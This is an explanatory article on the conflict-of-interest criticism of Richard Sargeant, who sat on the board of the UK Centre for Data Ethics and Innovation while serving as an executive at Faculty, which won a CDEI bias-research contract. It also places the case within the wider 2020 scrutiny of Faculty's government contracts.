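# Richard Sargeant's roles at Faculty and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation: the conflict-of-interest criticism

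## The two roles and the two organisations

Richard Sargeant sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a public body that advised the UK government on the ethics and governance of data and AI, while he was a senior executive at Faculty, a London AI company. In March 2020 the CDEI hired Faculty for research on bias in algorithms. Critics saw a conflict of interest, in which a private interest could affect, or reasonably be seen to affect, how someone carries out a public duty. Faculty replied that Sargeant had taken no part in the decision. The strength of the criticism depends first on what the CDEI's board controlled and how long he held both posts.

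### What the CDEI was for

The government announced the CDEI in 2017 and consulted on its design the following summer. Jeremy Wright, then Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, published the result that November in the UK Government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). The new body was to look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, describe good practice, and advise ministers on changes to law or regulation. It would not be a regulator and could not make anyone follow its advice, but ministers promised to answer its substantive recommendations within six months.

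The Centre began as an advisory committee inside Wright's department, DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants. Its chair answered to the Secretary of State for its performance and had to agree each year's work programme with him. The government promised to put the Centre on a statutory footing later, with its existence and powers set by Act of Parliament. Until then, it was not a separate legal entity, and DCMS signed its contracts, according to its two-year strategy (CDEI, 2019). Roger Taylor, the first chair, told MPs that he had £2.5 million for the coming year (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2019).

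Before the board existed, charities, campaign groups and academics who answered the consultation doubted that the CDEI could challenge unethical practice while keeping close links to business. Businesses complained that the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. In its reply, the UK Government treated ethics and innovation as mutually supporting. It agreed that the CDEI should be "mindful of potential conflicts of interest", but that passage concerns the differing interests of the people and groups affected by data use, not the outside jobs of board members.

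### The board and its powers

Wright announced the board alongside the consultation response. The UK Government's press release, *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*, named eleven members besides Taylor. DCMS had run an open competition over the summer, and the appointments were for two years from 26 November 2018. The members included a former chair of the broadcasting regulator Ofcom, an Oxford philosopher of information and the Bishop of Oxford. Others came from business: Edwina Dunn, chief executive of the data company StarCount; Kriti Sharma, a vice president for AI at the software firm Sage; and Sargeant, whom the government listed as "Chief Commercial Officer, ASI Data Science", as Faculty was then called.

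So the government deliberately put people from industry on the board, and Taylor presented the mix of members to MPs as a strength. The members also had real authority. In its strategy, the CDEI described the board as overseeing the organisation's work and recommendations and being accountable for them. Taylor said the board signed off the yearly letter in which the CDEI proposed its programme to the Secretary of State, and that the final agreement also needed the board's consent.

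Sargeant attended the CDEI board's first meeting, on 10 December 2018, according to the *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes*. The members agreed that two thirds of the board would make a quorum and that a simple majority of the quorum could approve a decision. With all twelve seats filled, including the chair's, a quorum was eight members, and five votes could approve a decision. The members discussed an outline of the strategy and broadly agreed its focus. They approved spending plans for the rest of the financial year, which included public engagement, a communications agency and external research. Staff agreed to bring the founding documents for the CDEI's first two projects, on online targeting and on bias in algorithms, to the next meeting for approval.

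None of this amounts to choosing suppliers. At that meeting the board approved spending by type of activity and postponed to a later session the question of which levels of decision should come to it. Members could also have influence without voting, because Taylor was to agree with each of them which areas of work they would join between meetings, and the bias project was one of the options. The general description of the board's powers is therefore not enough to establish whether a member could have affected a particular contract, which depends on the facts of that contract.

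The board later lost these powers. In a written statement in September 2021, the Secretary of State announced an advisory board with a changed role (Parallel Parliament, 2021). Under its terms of reference, members gave expert help on projects and advised on priorities, but were not responsible for spending the budget or for the final sign-off of publications (CDEI, *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2021). Faculty's contract dates from the time of the earlier, more powerful board, so the later terms do not show what Sargeant and his colleagues could decide in 2020.

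### What Faculty sold

Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andy Brookes founded the company in 2014 as Advanced Skills Initiative, a fellowship programme for people with PhDs. It later traded as ASI Data Science and became Faculty in February 2019, three months after Sargeant joined the CDEI's board. Anyone searching official documents for him or the company has to use all three names.

By then Faculty's main business was AI software and consulting. It helped one customer send fewer advertising flyers to people unlikely to buy anything, and another project aimed to reduce sandwich waste on planes. During the pandemic it helped the National Health Service forecast hospital admissions. Customers typically owned the models Faculty built for them, but Faculty kept the right to reuse certain algorithms and software libraries. Warner, its chief executive, said in 2020 that about 80 percent of the business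 came from the private sector and the rest from government. The company had also worked for the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum, and this link to Dominic Cummings influenced much of the later press coverage. In January 2026 the consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy Faculty.

Faculty could sell research to the CDEI, as it did in 2020. It could also gain or lose from the CDEI's advice on how public bodies should buy and check algorithms, because that advice could change its market. Any technology company with an executive on the board shared this second interest, and the government had accepted that when it chose the members. A contract, however, benefited one identifiable company.

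### Sargeant's career and the dates of both roles

Sargeant had spent much of his career in government. The fullest account of his career is *Richard Sargeant*, a profile by the Centre for Science and Policy, a Cambridge University centre where he held a fellowship from 2014 to 2016. He worked in the Prime Minister's Strategy Unit and at the Treasury, where he ran the Gowers Review of intellectual property. He was a founding member of the Government Digital Service, the Cabinet Office unit set up to improve online public services, and led its data and analytics programme. At the Home Office he was director of digital and data transformation. He had also been Google's head of public policy in the UK and had spent a year working for the government of Sierra Leone. As a student at Cambridge he co-founded the charity Engineers Without Borders UK.

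The best source for Sargeant's years at Faculty is a profile by his later employer, Boston Consulting Group (BCG). *Richard Sargeant* dates his time at Faculty to 2016–21 and his arrival at BCG to November 2021. The sources do not give the exact days he joined and left Faculty. BCG lists him as chief operating officer for the whole period, but the government in 2018 and a conference organiser in 2019 both called him chief commercial officer. He was a senior executive under either title and may have changed jobs within the company, though the sources do not settle this.

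His time at the CDEI began on 26 November 2018 and outlasted the original two-year term, as the CDEI's *Minutes* list him among those attending on 27 January 2021. He was one of the members who stayed on when the government remade the board that September. CDEI's *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021) lists him, misspelt "Richard Sergeant", among the board's technical specialists. According to the CDEI's *Minutes*, he attended the new board's first meeting on 27 October 2021 and was still attending on 25 October 2022.

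Sargeant is missing from the CDEI's register of members' interests as updated on 22 November 2022, and the CDEI's *Minutes* (2023) for 7 March list him neither as present nor as sending apologies. He very probably left in the four weeks between the October meeting and the register's update. The reason looks routine, since Dunn, Kate Rock and Adrian Weller, the three other founding members who had stayed on in 2021, also attended in October and are missing from the November register. The update came four days before the fourth anniversary of their original appointments, which suggests that their terms ended together. No announcement of his departure has been found to confirm this.

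Two other pages could mislead anyone checking these dates. CDEI's member list, *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, dated 25 April 2022, omits him, although he attended a meeting six months later. BCG's profile lists him as still serving on the board, which closed in September 2023.

Sargeant held both roles from 26 November 2018 until sometime in 2021, probably November at the latest. He therefore held both throughout 2020, including when the contract was awarded. In his last year at the CDEI, he worked for BCG rather than Faculty.

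### Conflicts of interest and the usual safeguards

Public bodies often want people with outside jobs. The National Archives' *Conflicts of interest policy* says such people bring valuable perspective and expertise, provided that the organisation identifies possible conflicts early and acts on them. So having a conflict is not misconduct, and a board drawn partly from industry will routinely have conflicts.

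Official policies commonly distinguish three kinds, and CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), the conflicts policy for its advisory board, covered them all:

- An actual conflict exists when a private interest bears on a decision that the person is helping to make now.
- A potential conflict exists when the interest does not bear on any current decision but could bear on a later one.
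- A perceived conflict exists when an outsider could reasonably think that the interest affects the person's judgement, whether or not it does.

The Department for International Trade's *DIT departmental board members' register of declared interests*, for 2020–21, sets an objective test for a perceived conflict, based on what "a reasonable member of the public" might think. A board member can therefore have a perceived conflict even if they are certain they are being fair.

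Suppose a woman sits on a town's library committee and is also sales director of a firm that makes shelving. Her conflict of interest is only potential while the committee has no plans to buy shelves. It becomes actual if her firm bids to supply them and she helps choose the winner. If she leaves the room for the decision and her firm wins anyway, a losing bidder may still suspect that her colleagues favoured her, so there is still a perceived conflict.

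Three safeguards deal with different parts of her problem. She can declare the job, in a standing register or at the start of a meeting, so that her colleagues know there is something to manage. She can recuse herself, taking no part in the decision, to give up her influence over it. Publishing the register and the minutes lets the losing bidder check that she did both, rather than rely on the committee's word. But if she had helped write the specification for the shelves months earlier, leaving the room for the vote would come too late.

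Other government advisory bodies combine the same safeguards but have different thresholds for recusal. Members of the Science Advisory Council at Defra, the environment department, withdraw when they feel they cannot act impartially, and the official record shows that they did so. The Council for Science and Technology (CST) gives members less discretion. Its rules require anyone with a conflict to tell the chairs in advance and to withdraw from both discussion and consideration of the matter.

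The government named Sargeant's employer when it announced his appointment to the CDEI board, and the technology lawyers' society SCL reprinted the name the next day in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018). Sargeant was also open about holding both roles, and his speaker biography for a 2019 technology conference, O'Reilly's *Richard Sargeant*, lists them in the same paragraph. The dispute was therefore never about a hidden job. The public could see from these disclosures that a conflict might arise, but not what he did about it as a board member when his employer won a CDEI contract sixteen months after his appointment.

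## The CDEI's contract with Faculty and the record of interests

The contract paid for research to support the Bias Review, the CDEI's study of bias in algorithmic decision-making, which it began in 2019 and published in November 2020. Sargeant was one of the small group of board members who steered the review. Procurement notices and board minutes give dates for most steps in the purchase. The minutes also record whether he was present at several important moments, but it is harder to establish what he did then.

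### How DCMS bought the research

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport advertised the work on 25 September 2019. Its tender notice, *Technical analysis and comparison of approaches to bias identification and mitigation* (2019), required the supplier to compare the available ways of finding and reducing bias in algorithms, and then to write detailed technical standards for products and services that do this. The CDEI would provide a first list of tools and the supplier would fill the gaps, concentrating on financial services and recruitment. The CDEI meant to use the results in recommendations to government that it planned to publish in March 2020.

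DCMS used an open procedure, in which any firm may bid. Bids were due by noon on 25 October, a month after DCMS advertised the contract. The notice gave the contract's value as £125,000 before VAT and the planned dates of the work as 25 November 2019 to 31 January 2020. Bidders had to keep their offers open for at least three months.

Four firms bid for the contract, according to *Technical Analysis and Comparison of Approaches to Bias Identification and Mitigation* (2020), the award notice from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). Price counted for 30% of the marks and quality for 70%, split between methodology (30), skills, expertise and capacity (20), understanding of the sector (15) and data protection (5). DCMS concluded the £125,000 contract with Faculty Science Ltd on 19 March 2020. Contracts Finder (2020), the government's website for public contracts, lists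 the work as running from 23 March to 12 June.

An open competition with four bidders is a safeguard against favouritism, but outsiders cannot easily check how well it worked here, because the award notice omits the scores, the losing prices, and the names of the losing bidders and the markers. The contract's value equals the estimate DCMS had advertised. If Faculty bid that price, it did not win by undercutting the estimate. Unless its rivals bid more, its advantage lay in the quality marks, which depend more on the markers' judgement than the price marks do.

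The date of the decision is also uncertain. DCMS signed the contract four months after the planned start, in the month when the CDEI had hoped to publish its recommendations. Yet the CDEI's minutes for 30 April 2020 describe the competition as "completed last year". Officials may have chosen Faculty in late 2019 and taken months to sign, or the minute-taker may have meant only that bidding had closed. The date affects how to interpret Sargeant's attendance at board meetings that winter, when Faculty was waiting for either a decision or a signature.

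### The steering group and the board meetings before the award

Sargeant had been on the Bias Review's steering group for eight months when DCMS advertised the work, unless he had left by then. The CDEI's minutes for 31 January 2019 list him and Kriti Sharma as its members and Adrian Weller as a secondary member. The group was to meet in early February and then every six weeks, which would have allowed about six meetings before the tender. At the January meeting, the board also suggested that the review might examine how banks and public bodies buy technology from its providers. Faculty was one such provider. The minutes attribute the suggestion to the board as a whole.

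At the next meeting, on 6 March 2019, staff explained that the steering groups would have no formal decision-making powers over spending, according to the CDEI's minutes. The board kept those powers for itself and agreed a process for signing off specific spending during the year. The minutes do not describe the process or give a threshold above which a purchase needed the board's approval. The bias research contract, at £125,000, was a twentieth of the £2.5 million that Taylor had told MPs he would have for the year, so the board may well have expected to see it.

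Sargeant attended the meeting on 12 December 2019, seven weeks after bids closed. The CDEI's minutes record no declared interests and mention neither the tender nor the Bias Review. At the meeting on 23 January 2020, which Sargeant also attended, the review team asked the board to agree the structure of the final report and to comment on the main emerging recommendations. The minutes again record no declared interests, although Faculty, his employer, had by then bid to supply research for the same review. No record shows whether he knew how the competition stood.

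Sargeant missed the next meeting, on 19 March 2020, the day DCMS concluded the contract. The CDEI's minutes do not indicate that he recused himself. Sharma also sent apologies, and the minutes give no reason for either absence. The board discussed the review's tone, key findings and recommendations, and agreed to postpone publication because of the pandemic. The minutes do not mention Faculty or any decision about a contract, so there may have been nothing on the agenda for him to withdraw from.

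### The meeting of 30 April 2020

Six weeks later the board met by video, and this time Sargeant attended. The CDEI's minutes state under declarations of interest, "There were no declared interests." Under the fifth item, three Faculty employees presented the scope and approach of their work and their progress so far. The minutes name the company, call it "a specialist AI firm" and mention the competition it had won, but they do not mention that Sargeant was one of its senior executives.

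The board had handled a similar case differently fifteen months earlier. In January 2019 Baroness Kate Rock told her colleagues that she was a senior adviser to Instinctif Partners, a firm the CDEI had hired to run a communications workshop. The CDEI's minutes record in two sentences her connection to the firm and that she took no part in the procurement, which are the facts a reader needs to judge the conflict. Sargeant was present when she disclosed the connection. His own connection to Faculty was closer, since he was an executive there rather than an adviser. The Faculty contract was probably also much larger than the workshop fee, though the minutes do not give that fee.

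The difference could have innocent explanations. The government had announced where Sargeant worked when it appointed him, so everyone on the board could be expected to know, and some members may have seen no need for him to repeat it. He could also have declared the interest on a form. According to the CDEI's minutes, staff told the board in June 2019 that they were refreshing the register of interests and would send members the form, so members did make declarations outside meetings. The chair, who ran the item on interests, and the staff who wrote the minutes also share responsibility for what the public record contains.

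Even so, a form cannot replace a declaration at a meeting, which links the member's job to a particular agenda item and lets the chair decide whether the member should speak, stay silent or leave. The April minutes record no such decision. It is unclear which written rules the board was following, because the conflicts policy the CDEI published for its advisory board dates from 28 October 2021, eighteen months after the meeting.

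The minutes also do not show whether Sargeant stayed for the presentation. They list the three Faculty speakers as present for that item only, and the March minutes record that a DCMS official joined for one item, but there is no such note beside Sargeant's name. This is only slight evidence that he stayed, because staff may have recorded partial attendance for guests but not for members who stepped out. The minutes record an update and no decision, and they do not show whether he spoke if he was there.

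### The register of interests

At the April meeting the CDEI also agreed to publish the board's register of interests, which had existed in some form since at least the previous summer. It put the register online the next day, 1 May 2020, nearly eighteen months after the members' appointments began. The Faculty presentation and the decision to publish the register happened on the same day, but nothing in the minutes connects them.

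Sargeant's 2020 entry in the record of interests has not been found. The CDEI's edition of November 2022 is still online, but it no longer includes him. His job at Faculty was already public, but the entry could show whether he also owned part of the company, since an owner gains from a contract more directly than a salaried employee does. The 2022 edition lists some members' shareholdings as well as their employment, and the first edition may have done the same.

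At the CDEI's meeting on 24 September 2020, which Sargeant attended, members declared "a number of new interests", but the minutes do not identify the interests or the members who held them. Staff asked members to send the details for publication. The register's update history lists only two changes after the first edition: the addition of Neil Lawrence, who was not on the board in 2020, and an update in November 2022. So the September declarations may never have appeared in the public register, unless staff added them without logging the change.

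### What Faculty produced and how the CDEI used it

Faculty described its work in a December 2020 blog post, *The CDEI algorithmic bias report is a significant step forward*. The company had written a technical report on strategies for reducing bias, drafted technical standards for data scientists, and built an app to demonstrate them. The CDEI published all three. The post mentions the competitive tender but not Sargeant's seat on the board.

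The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's demonstration, *ML Bias Mitigation*, uses one dataset from finance and one from recruitment. The researchers trained models on each and applied different methods of reducing bias so that users could compare the results. They used open-source versions of the methods where they could and wrote minimal versions where none existed. They released the code, so anyone who suspected that the comparison favoured one approach could repeat it.

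Work of this kind still involves choices that a supplier could influence, because fairness has several mathematical definitions that can conflict. Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups, and 60 people in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A perfectly accurate model approves 60 and 40, so it makes no errors about either group but approves them at different rates. To approve 50 from each, the bank would have to turn down ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not. The preface to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* (2020) says that such definitions are often contradictory and that no formula can decide between them, and concludes that data scientists alone should not settle what is fair.

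Faculty agreed, at least about companies like itself. In its blog post, Faculty argues that regulators often lack technical expertise, and that private firms have it but "should not be allowed to independently set standards". On this view, a public body should commission the standards and a company should help to write them, which is what happened with the bias research contract. This arrangement depends on the public body judging the company's work independently, which is harder when one of the company's executives sits on the public body's board.

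The CDEI treated Faculty's research as one source among several. Its *Summary Slide Deck CDEI review into bias in algorithmic decision making* lists commissioned research on bias mitigation in the review's evidence base, alongside commissioned research on policing and interviews with finance and recruitment companies, and links to Faculty's report. When the review came out, the CDEI promised in its *Overview of our review into bias in algorithmic decision making* (2020) to draw on the draft standards, along with other material, to help regulators, industry bodies and government departments define norms for detecting and reducing bias.

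Faculty's research probably did not set the direction of the review. The board discussed the main recommendations in January 2020 and the key findings on 19 March, before Faculty started work on 23 March. The research could still have changed the details, since the CDEI did not publish the review until November.

### Faculty's reply and the stages of the contract

According to a secondhand summary of the press coverage, Faculty responded to the criticism by saying that its executive on the CDEI's board had recused himself from the decision to hire the company. The summary does not name Sargeant, but he was the only board member the government had listed as coming from Faculty. The original wording of Faculty's response has not been found, and it is uncertain which newspaper article first carried it.

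None of the minutes described above contradicts the reply, but they show Sargeant neither taking part in choosing a supplier nor withdrawing from the choice, so the claim rests on the company's word. The claim also covers only the choice of supplier, and a member of the board and steering group could have affected the contract at other stages.

The reply is least helpful on the specification. Someone at the CDEI had to decide, before September 2019, what research to buy and what a good bid would contain, and a steering group would be a natural place to discuss this. Under the rules, steering groups had no power over spending, but a member could shape a specification without approving a budget. No minutes of the group's meetings have surfaced, and the board's minutes do not show whether Sargeant was still in the group by then or whether the group saw a draft. The published specification shows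 no sign of tailoring. It is broad, and the two industries it concentrates on were among those the review team had proposed in January. Even so, a firm with an executive in the steering group might have understood better than its rivals what the CDEI wanted. There is no evidence that Sargeant passed anything on, but to remove the suspicion he would have had to recuse himself from discussions of the research before the specification took shape.

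The reply is most believable about the scoring of bids. DCMS ran the competition through its commercial team, and nothing suggests that board members marked bids. But if officials alone chose the supplier, Sargeant had no role in the decision from which to recuse himself. Faculty may have used "recused" loosely, or the board or some of its members may have had a say, perhaps under the sign-off process agreed in March 2019, while Sargeant stood aside. The minutes for December, January and March record no such approval, though the board could have given it at another meeting or by email.

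His absence from the meeting on 19 March, the day the contract was signed, is consistent with the reply but does not confirm it. If officials had picked Faculty in 2019, that meeting would have been irrelevant to the choice, and the relevant recusal would have been months earlier.

Once Faculty began work, someone had to judge whether it was doing the work well, and the presentation on 30 April was part of that. A recusal from the hiring decision would not cover this evaluation. If Sargeant stayed for the presentation, board members may have found it harder to criticise the work, even if he said nothing. He could easily have avoided the problem by leaving for that item and reading the minutes afterwards.

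The reply does not cover the use of the results either. Sargeant attended the board meeting in September 2020 where members discussed the review's recommendations and agreed to publish as soon as possible, and the CDEI's minutes list him again on 26 November, the day before publication. The whole board signed the preface. The review's conclusions include a call for "a skilled industry of third parties who can provide support and assurance" to organisations that test their algorithms for bias. Faculty and its competitors were well placed to join such an industry. Faculty's research was a more specific interest, because the board was putting its name to a review that relied partly on work by one member's employer. It is unknown whether Sargeant stepped back from those parts of the review.

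## What press and Parliament asked in 2020, and the replies

Sargeant's two posts were a minor part of a much larger story about Faculty in 2020. Reporters and campaigners suspected that the company owed its government work to friends in power. Most of their questions concerned Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, and Lord Agnew, a minister who owned shares in the company.

### Why Faculty drew attention

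Cummings ran Vote Leave, the campaign to leave the European Union, in the 2016 referendum and hired the company to model data for it. Ben Warner did that work, according to The New European. He later ran the Conservative Party's data modelling in the 2019 election and then advised Downing Street on data and technology. His brother Marc is Faculty's chief executive.

The pandemic made these connections matter more. In March 2020 NHSX, the health service's digital unit, brought in Faculty alongside Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and Google to build a "data store" showing where the virus was spreading and which hospitals had spare beds and ventilators. Both Warners also attended meetings of SAGE, the scientific group advising ministers in emergencies. Marc Warner went as an observer for NHSX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data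 Mining*. When critics objected that a private contractor might be influencing policy, he said his client had asked him to attend.

Much of the suspicion came from secrecy. The government did not publish the data store contracts until June, hours before the news site openDemocracy and the campaign group Foxglove were due to start legal proceedings. The NHS had said the companies could not use the data for their own purposes. But the published contract had originally given Faculty and Palantir intellectual property rights that would let them train their technology and profit from the work. Government lawyers said a later amendment had fixed this, according to Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020).

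The housing ministry first published its £400,000 Faculty contract with parts blacked out, and released the full text only after a debate in the House of Lords. It then emerged that Faculty had been analysing tweets about the pandemic, which Silkie Carlo of the privacy group Big Brother Watch called "AI-powered mass political surveillance". Faculty told The New European that it had used only public posts containing the words "covid" or "coronavirus", and had removed usernames when it collected them. The ministry said it was satisfied with the work.

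### Lord Agnew's shares

Agnew had the clearest conflict of interest. As a minister at the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, he oversaw the Government Digital Service, which had to approve departments' digital spending above £100,000. Spotlight on Corruption, an anti-corruption group, set out the details on 23 April in *Are conflicts of interest being managed properly in government during COVID-19?* (2020). He held 5% of one class of Faculty's shares, with full voting rights and a claim on dividends, and 1% of another. The shares had a total nominal value of £91,642, which is probably the source of the newspapers' £90,000 figure. Nominal value is a share's face value, so a buyer might have paid much more.

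The Cabinet Office replied that Agnew had reported his Faculty shares to his department's most senior civil servant, as the Ministerial Code requires, and had no part in awarding the NHSX contract. In May a government spokesperson said he had no part in awarding any of the contracts Faculty had won while he was a minister. These replies addressed concealment and direct influence, but Spotlight on Corruption was also worried about a perceived conflict, because the minister supervising digital spending owned part of a digital supplier. It wanted him to sell his shares.

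He eventually gave up the shares, or at least control of them. Digital Health, citing the National Audit Office, gives the date as 23 August 2020. Press reports in early September said the shares were in a blind trust, in which trustees manage them without consulting the owner, and that he would still receive the financial returns.

### The payments from Cummings's company

In July the Guardian reported that Dynamic Maps, a private consultancy Cummings owned, had paid Faculty almost £260,000 in 2018 and 2019. A company document listed Dynamic Maps as a "customer", but neither Cummings nor Faculty would explain what it had bought.

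The payments show that Cummings's company had a business relationship with Faculty that lasted into the year he entered Downing Street. They are not evidence that Faculty paid for his favour, because the money went from his company to Faculty. The refusal to explain the relationship prolonged the coverage.

Faculty's lawyers denied any preferential treatment. In a statement quoted by The New European, the company said, "We win work on the strength of our results." A Downing Street spokeswoman said that Faculty's contracts had all followed proper procedures, that Cummings had given up his commercial roles on becoming an adviser, and that special advisers cannot authorise public spending. An adviser can influence a purchase without authorising it, so the rule on spending does not rule out favouritism. But the outlets that followed the story gave no evidence that Cummings had steered a contract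 to Faculty, and some of the company's government work dates from 2018, before he became an adviser.

### Why the contract totals differ

Reports in 2020 gave different figures for Faculty's government work. In June, Paul counted at least nine contracts in *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty*, an article for the technology site Digit. In November, *Deals examined by National Audit Office as part of coronavirus contracts probe*, a Press Association report published by LBC, listed three that the National Audit Office had examined.

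| Month in 2020 | Source | Contracts counted | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Spotlight on Corruption | 4 on the Contracts Finder website | £574,000 |
| May | Infosecurity Magazine | 7 in 18 months | about £280,000 |
| June | Paul | at least 9 in 18 months | not given |
| July | The New European | 13 since early 2018 | £3 million |
| November | LBC | 3 for pandemic work | £2.99 million |

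The May total of £280,000 for seven contracts is almost certainly wrong. Infosecurity Magazine described a £250,000 review of how government could use AI and a £32,000 scheme to place data scientists in city governments, which alone come to £282,000. The same article also lists a £264,000 contract with the business department and a £600,000 one with the Home Office. The Guardian, which it was summarising, may have given £280,000 as the value of two contracts, and others may then have mistaken it for the value of all seven. The New World's *AI firm hired by Vote Leave wins seven government contracts* has nearly the same figure, "more than £280,000". The New European still used that figure after reporting the £3 million total.

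The July count includes more contracts because it goes back to early 2018. Its total is close to that of the three contracts in the November list only by coincidence. The largest of those three, worth £2.33 million, did not appear on Contracts Finder until September. If the July count left it out, Faculty's total since 2018 was above £5 million.

DCMS signed the bias research contract in March 2020, within the period the July count covered. The £125,000 contract would have been about 4% of the £3 million.

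### What the National Audit Office found

The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, published its *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* on 18 November 2020. The report covered contracts that government departments and their agencies had awarded by 31 July in response to the pandemic. Auditors chose 20 of these contracts for close examination because they seemed risky, so the results do not represent government buying as a whole.

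Three of the 20 were Faculty's contracts with the housing ministry (£400,000), the business department (£264,000) and NHSX (£2.33 million). The first two departments had no record of considering conflicts of interest. NHSX had considered them and found none, but there was no record of why it had chosen Faculty. The NHSX contract was published five months after work began, although official guidance recommended publication within 90 days of an award.

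UKAuthority reported that all three were direct awards through G-Cloud, a government catalogue of approved technology suppliers. A public body can buy through G-Cloud without advertising the work, but it must document how it chose the supplier. The missing record at NHSX therefore counts against the government's assurance that everyone had followed the rules.

It also complicates Faculty's defence. The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m* reported that the company's lawyers had said its NHS contract came from a tender that Cummings did not influence. They may have meant an earlier contract, for NHSX's AI Lab, which paid Faculty £930,000. Paul similarly said the housing ministry's contract came from a competition in which nobody else bid, but the auditors classed it as a direct award. Faculty may well have been the best firm for the work, but a direct award cannot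 show that, because the buyer did not have to compare Faculty with any rival.

Agnew had declared his shares, and the NAO found no evidence that he was involved in the three contracts. The auditors also had reason to think he was not involved, because neither of his departments needed to review the contracts. But they noted that the rules explained how to manage a minister's interests only within a single department. Agnew's responsibilities for procurement ran across government.

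The NAO did not examine the CDEI's contract with Faculty. DCMS had advertised that work before the pandemic, and it is not among the three Faculty contracts in the Press Association's list. The audit therefore neither clears nor implicates Sargeant, and its finding about Agnew does not extend to him.

The auditors' reasoning is still useful for judging the CDEI's contract. They thought competition helped to keep procurement fair, and that written records of conflicts mattered even more without it. Of £17.3 billion in new pandemic contracts, less than £0.2 billion went through a competition at the time of purchase. The CDEI's contract had four bidders, which gave it more protection than Faculty's three pandemic contracts had. But the public record does not show how Sargeant's conflict of interest was managed, and the auditors criticised two departments for a similar gap. DCMS may have kept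 a note in its files.

The government answered the NAO mainly by pointing to the emergency. Julia Lopez, a Cabinet Office minister, said that it had needed to buy vital supplies with extreme urgency and made "no apology for that". The official *Statement on government procurement following this week’s NAO report* also began with the shortage of protective equipment. When MPs debated the findings on 9 December, the minister who replied denied that the story was one of "Tory corruption", according to Parallel Parliament's *Covid-19* (2020). Urgency is a good reason to buy masks without a competition, but a weaker excuse for not recording why a department chose a data company. It has no bearing on the CDEI's contract, which took almost six months from advertisement to signature.

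### How far the scrutiny reached Sargeant

The Guardian appears to have raised the CDEI connection in its July article on the Dynamic Maps payments. The secondhand summary of Faculty's reply about recusal cites that article as its source. It is unclear whether the newspaper named Sargeant.

Other outlets did not pursue the point. The New European and The Week retold the July story without mentioning the CDEI or Sargeant. In August, Byline Times' *Poachers to Gamekeepers?* attacked DCMS for listing Faculty in a directory of British online safety companies, but did not mention that a Faculty executive sat on the board of the CDEI, an advisory body inside the same department. In December, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *What now for Downing Street’s data revolution?* asked who would oversee the government's use of data but did not mention the CDEI.

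Spotlight on Corruption had gone further than most in tracing Faculty's links to government. It checked the company's filings and named another shareholder, Mike Bracken, a co-founder of the Government Digital Service. It did not mention Sargeant either. The omission is only weak evidence that he held no large stake, because the group named Bracken as one example among several shareholders with government connections.

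No parliamentary question or speech from 2020 that names Sargeant has come to light, though a member could have raised Faculty's place on the CDEI board without naming him. Ian Lucas, a former MP who had sat on the committee that scrutinised DCMS, complained to Byline Times that the government was centralising data and that "None of this is subject to scrutiny within Parliament." He was speaking about the government's plans in general, not the CDEI.

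The parliamentary questions about the CDEI that have surfaced from that period were about other matters. One concerned its legal status, and another, on 1 September 2020, concerned DCMS's part in appointing Roger Taylor as chair. John Whittingdale, a DCMS minister, replied six days later that the then Secretary of State had appointed Taylor in July 2018 after "an open and fair competition".

Little of the scrutiny of Faculty therefore concerned Sargeant. One likely reason is that his case did not fit the main story, which was about political favour. Taylor and Sargeant both received their posts in 2018, before Cummings entered Downing Street, and the contract was small and openly advertised. The charge against Sargeant concerned what a board member should do when his employer bids for the board's work, and did not depend on political favour. No one is known to have asked a minister about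 that charge in 2020.

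## How independent the CDEI could be

The CDEI had to be able to criticise ministers, although they funded it and appointed its board. It also had to advise on the technology industry without favouring its own members' employers. The criticism of Sargeant concerns only independence from industry, but the two kinds of independence were connected, because the CDEI had no legal power to demand information and had to rely on companies' goodwill.

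### The promise of a statute

In its June 2018 consultation, the UK government called a statutory footing "critical in building the Centre's long term capacity, independence and authority" and promised one as soon as possible. By November, it promised one "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", if Parliament had time. The minister Margot James told the Commons that the CDEI would become "totally independent of the Government in due course", according to the transcript in Streetguide's *Parliamentary Debate*.

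Taylor was more relaxed about it in his evidence in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2019). He hoped to deal with the matter early in 2020, but doubted that a statute would make "the blindest bit of difference", because the board would act independently anyway. When the MP Vicky Ford pressed him, he agreed that the law ought to secure the body's independence. Until then, he said, its independence depended on "the behaviour of the individuals" on the board.

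He also said that if a government department refused to cooperate with the CDEI, all he could do was say so publicly. The CDEI's funding came through DCMS and was not conditional on particular projects, but he said he would be nervous if future funding were tied to them too tightly. Nobody had yet decided whether the CDEI should eventually report to Parliament instead of a minister.

The board expected the change throughout 2019. According to the CDEI's minutes, members discussing a paper on smart speakers in June noted that some information could come only from the companies that made and sold the technology, which might show why the CDEI needed legal powers to obtain it. In September they discussed what legislation could settle, including the body's powers and how to fund it outside central government, as the CDEI recorded. Taylor was still stressing the importance of a statutory footing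 in February 2020, at an event in Parliament hosted by Policy Connect's group on data analytics.

By May 2020 the board was preparing its case for money in the autumn Spending Review. According to the CDEI's minutes, which list Sargeant as present, members discussed the need to show that the CDEI could help with national priorities such as economic recovery and "a successful exit from the EU" and, under the same item, the balance between independence and closeness to government. A body that has to win its budget by being useful to ministers has a reason to choose its criticisms carefully, though the minutes contain no sign that the board softened any advice.

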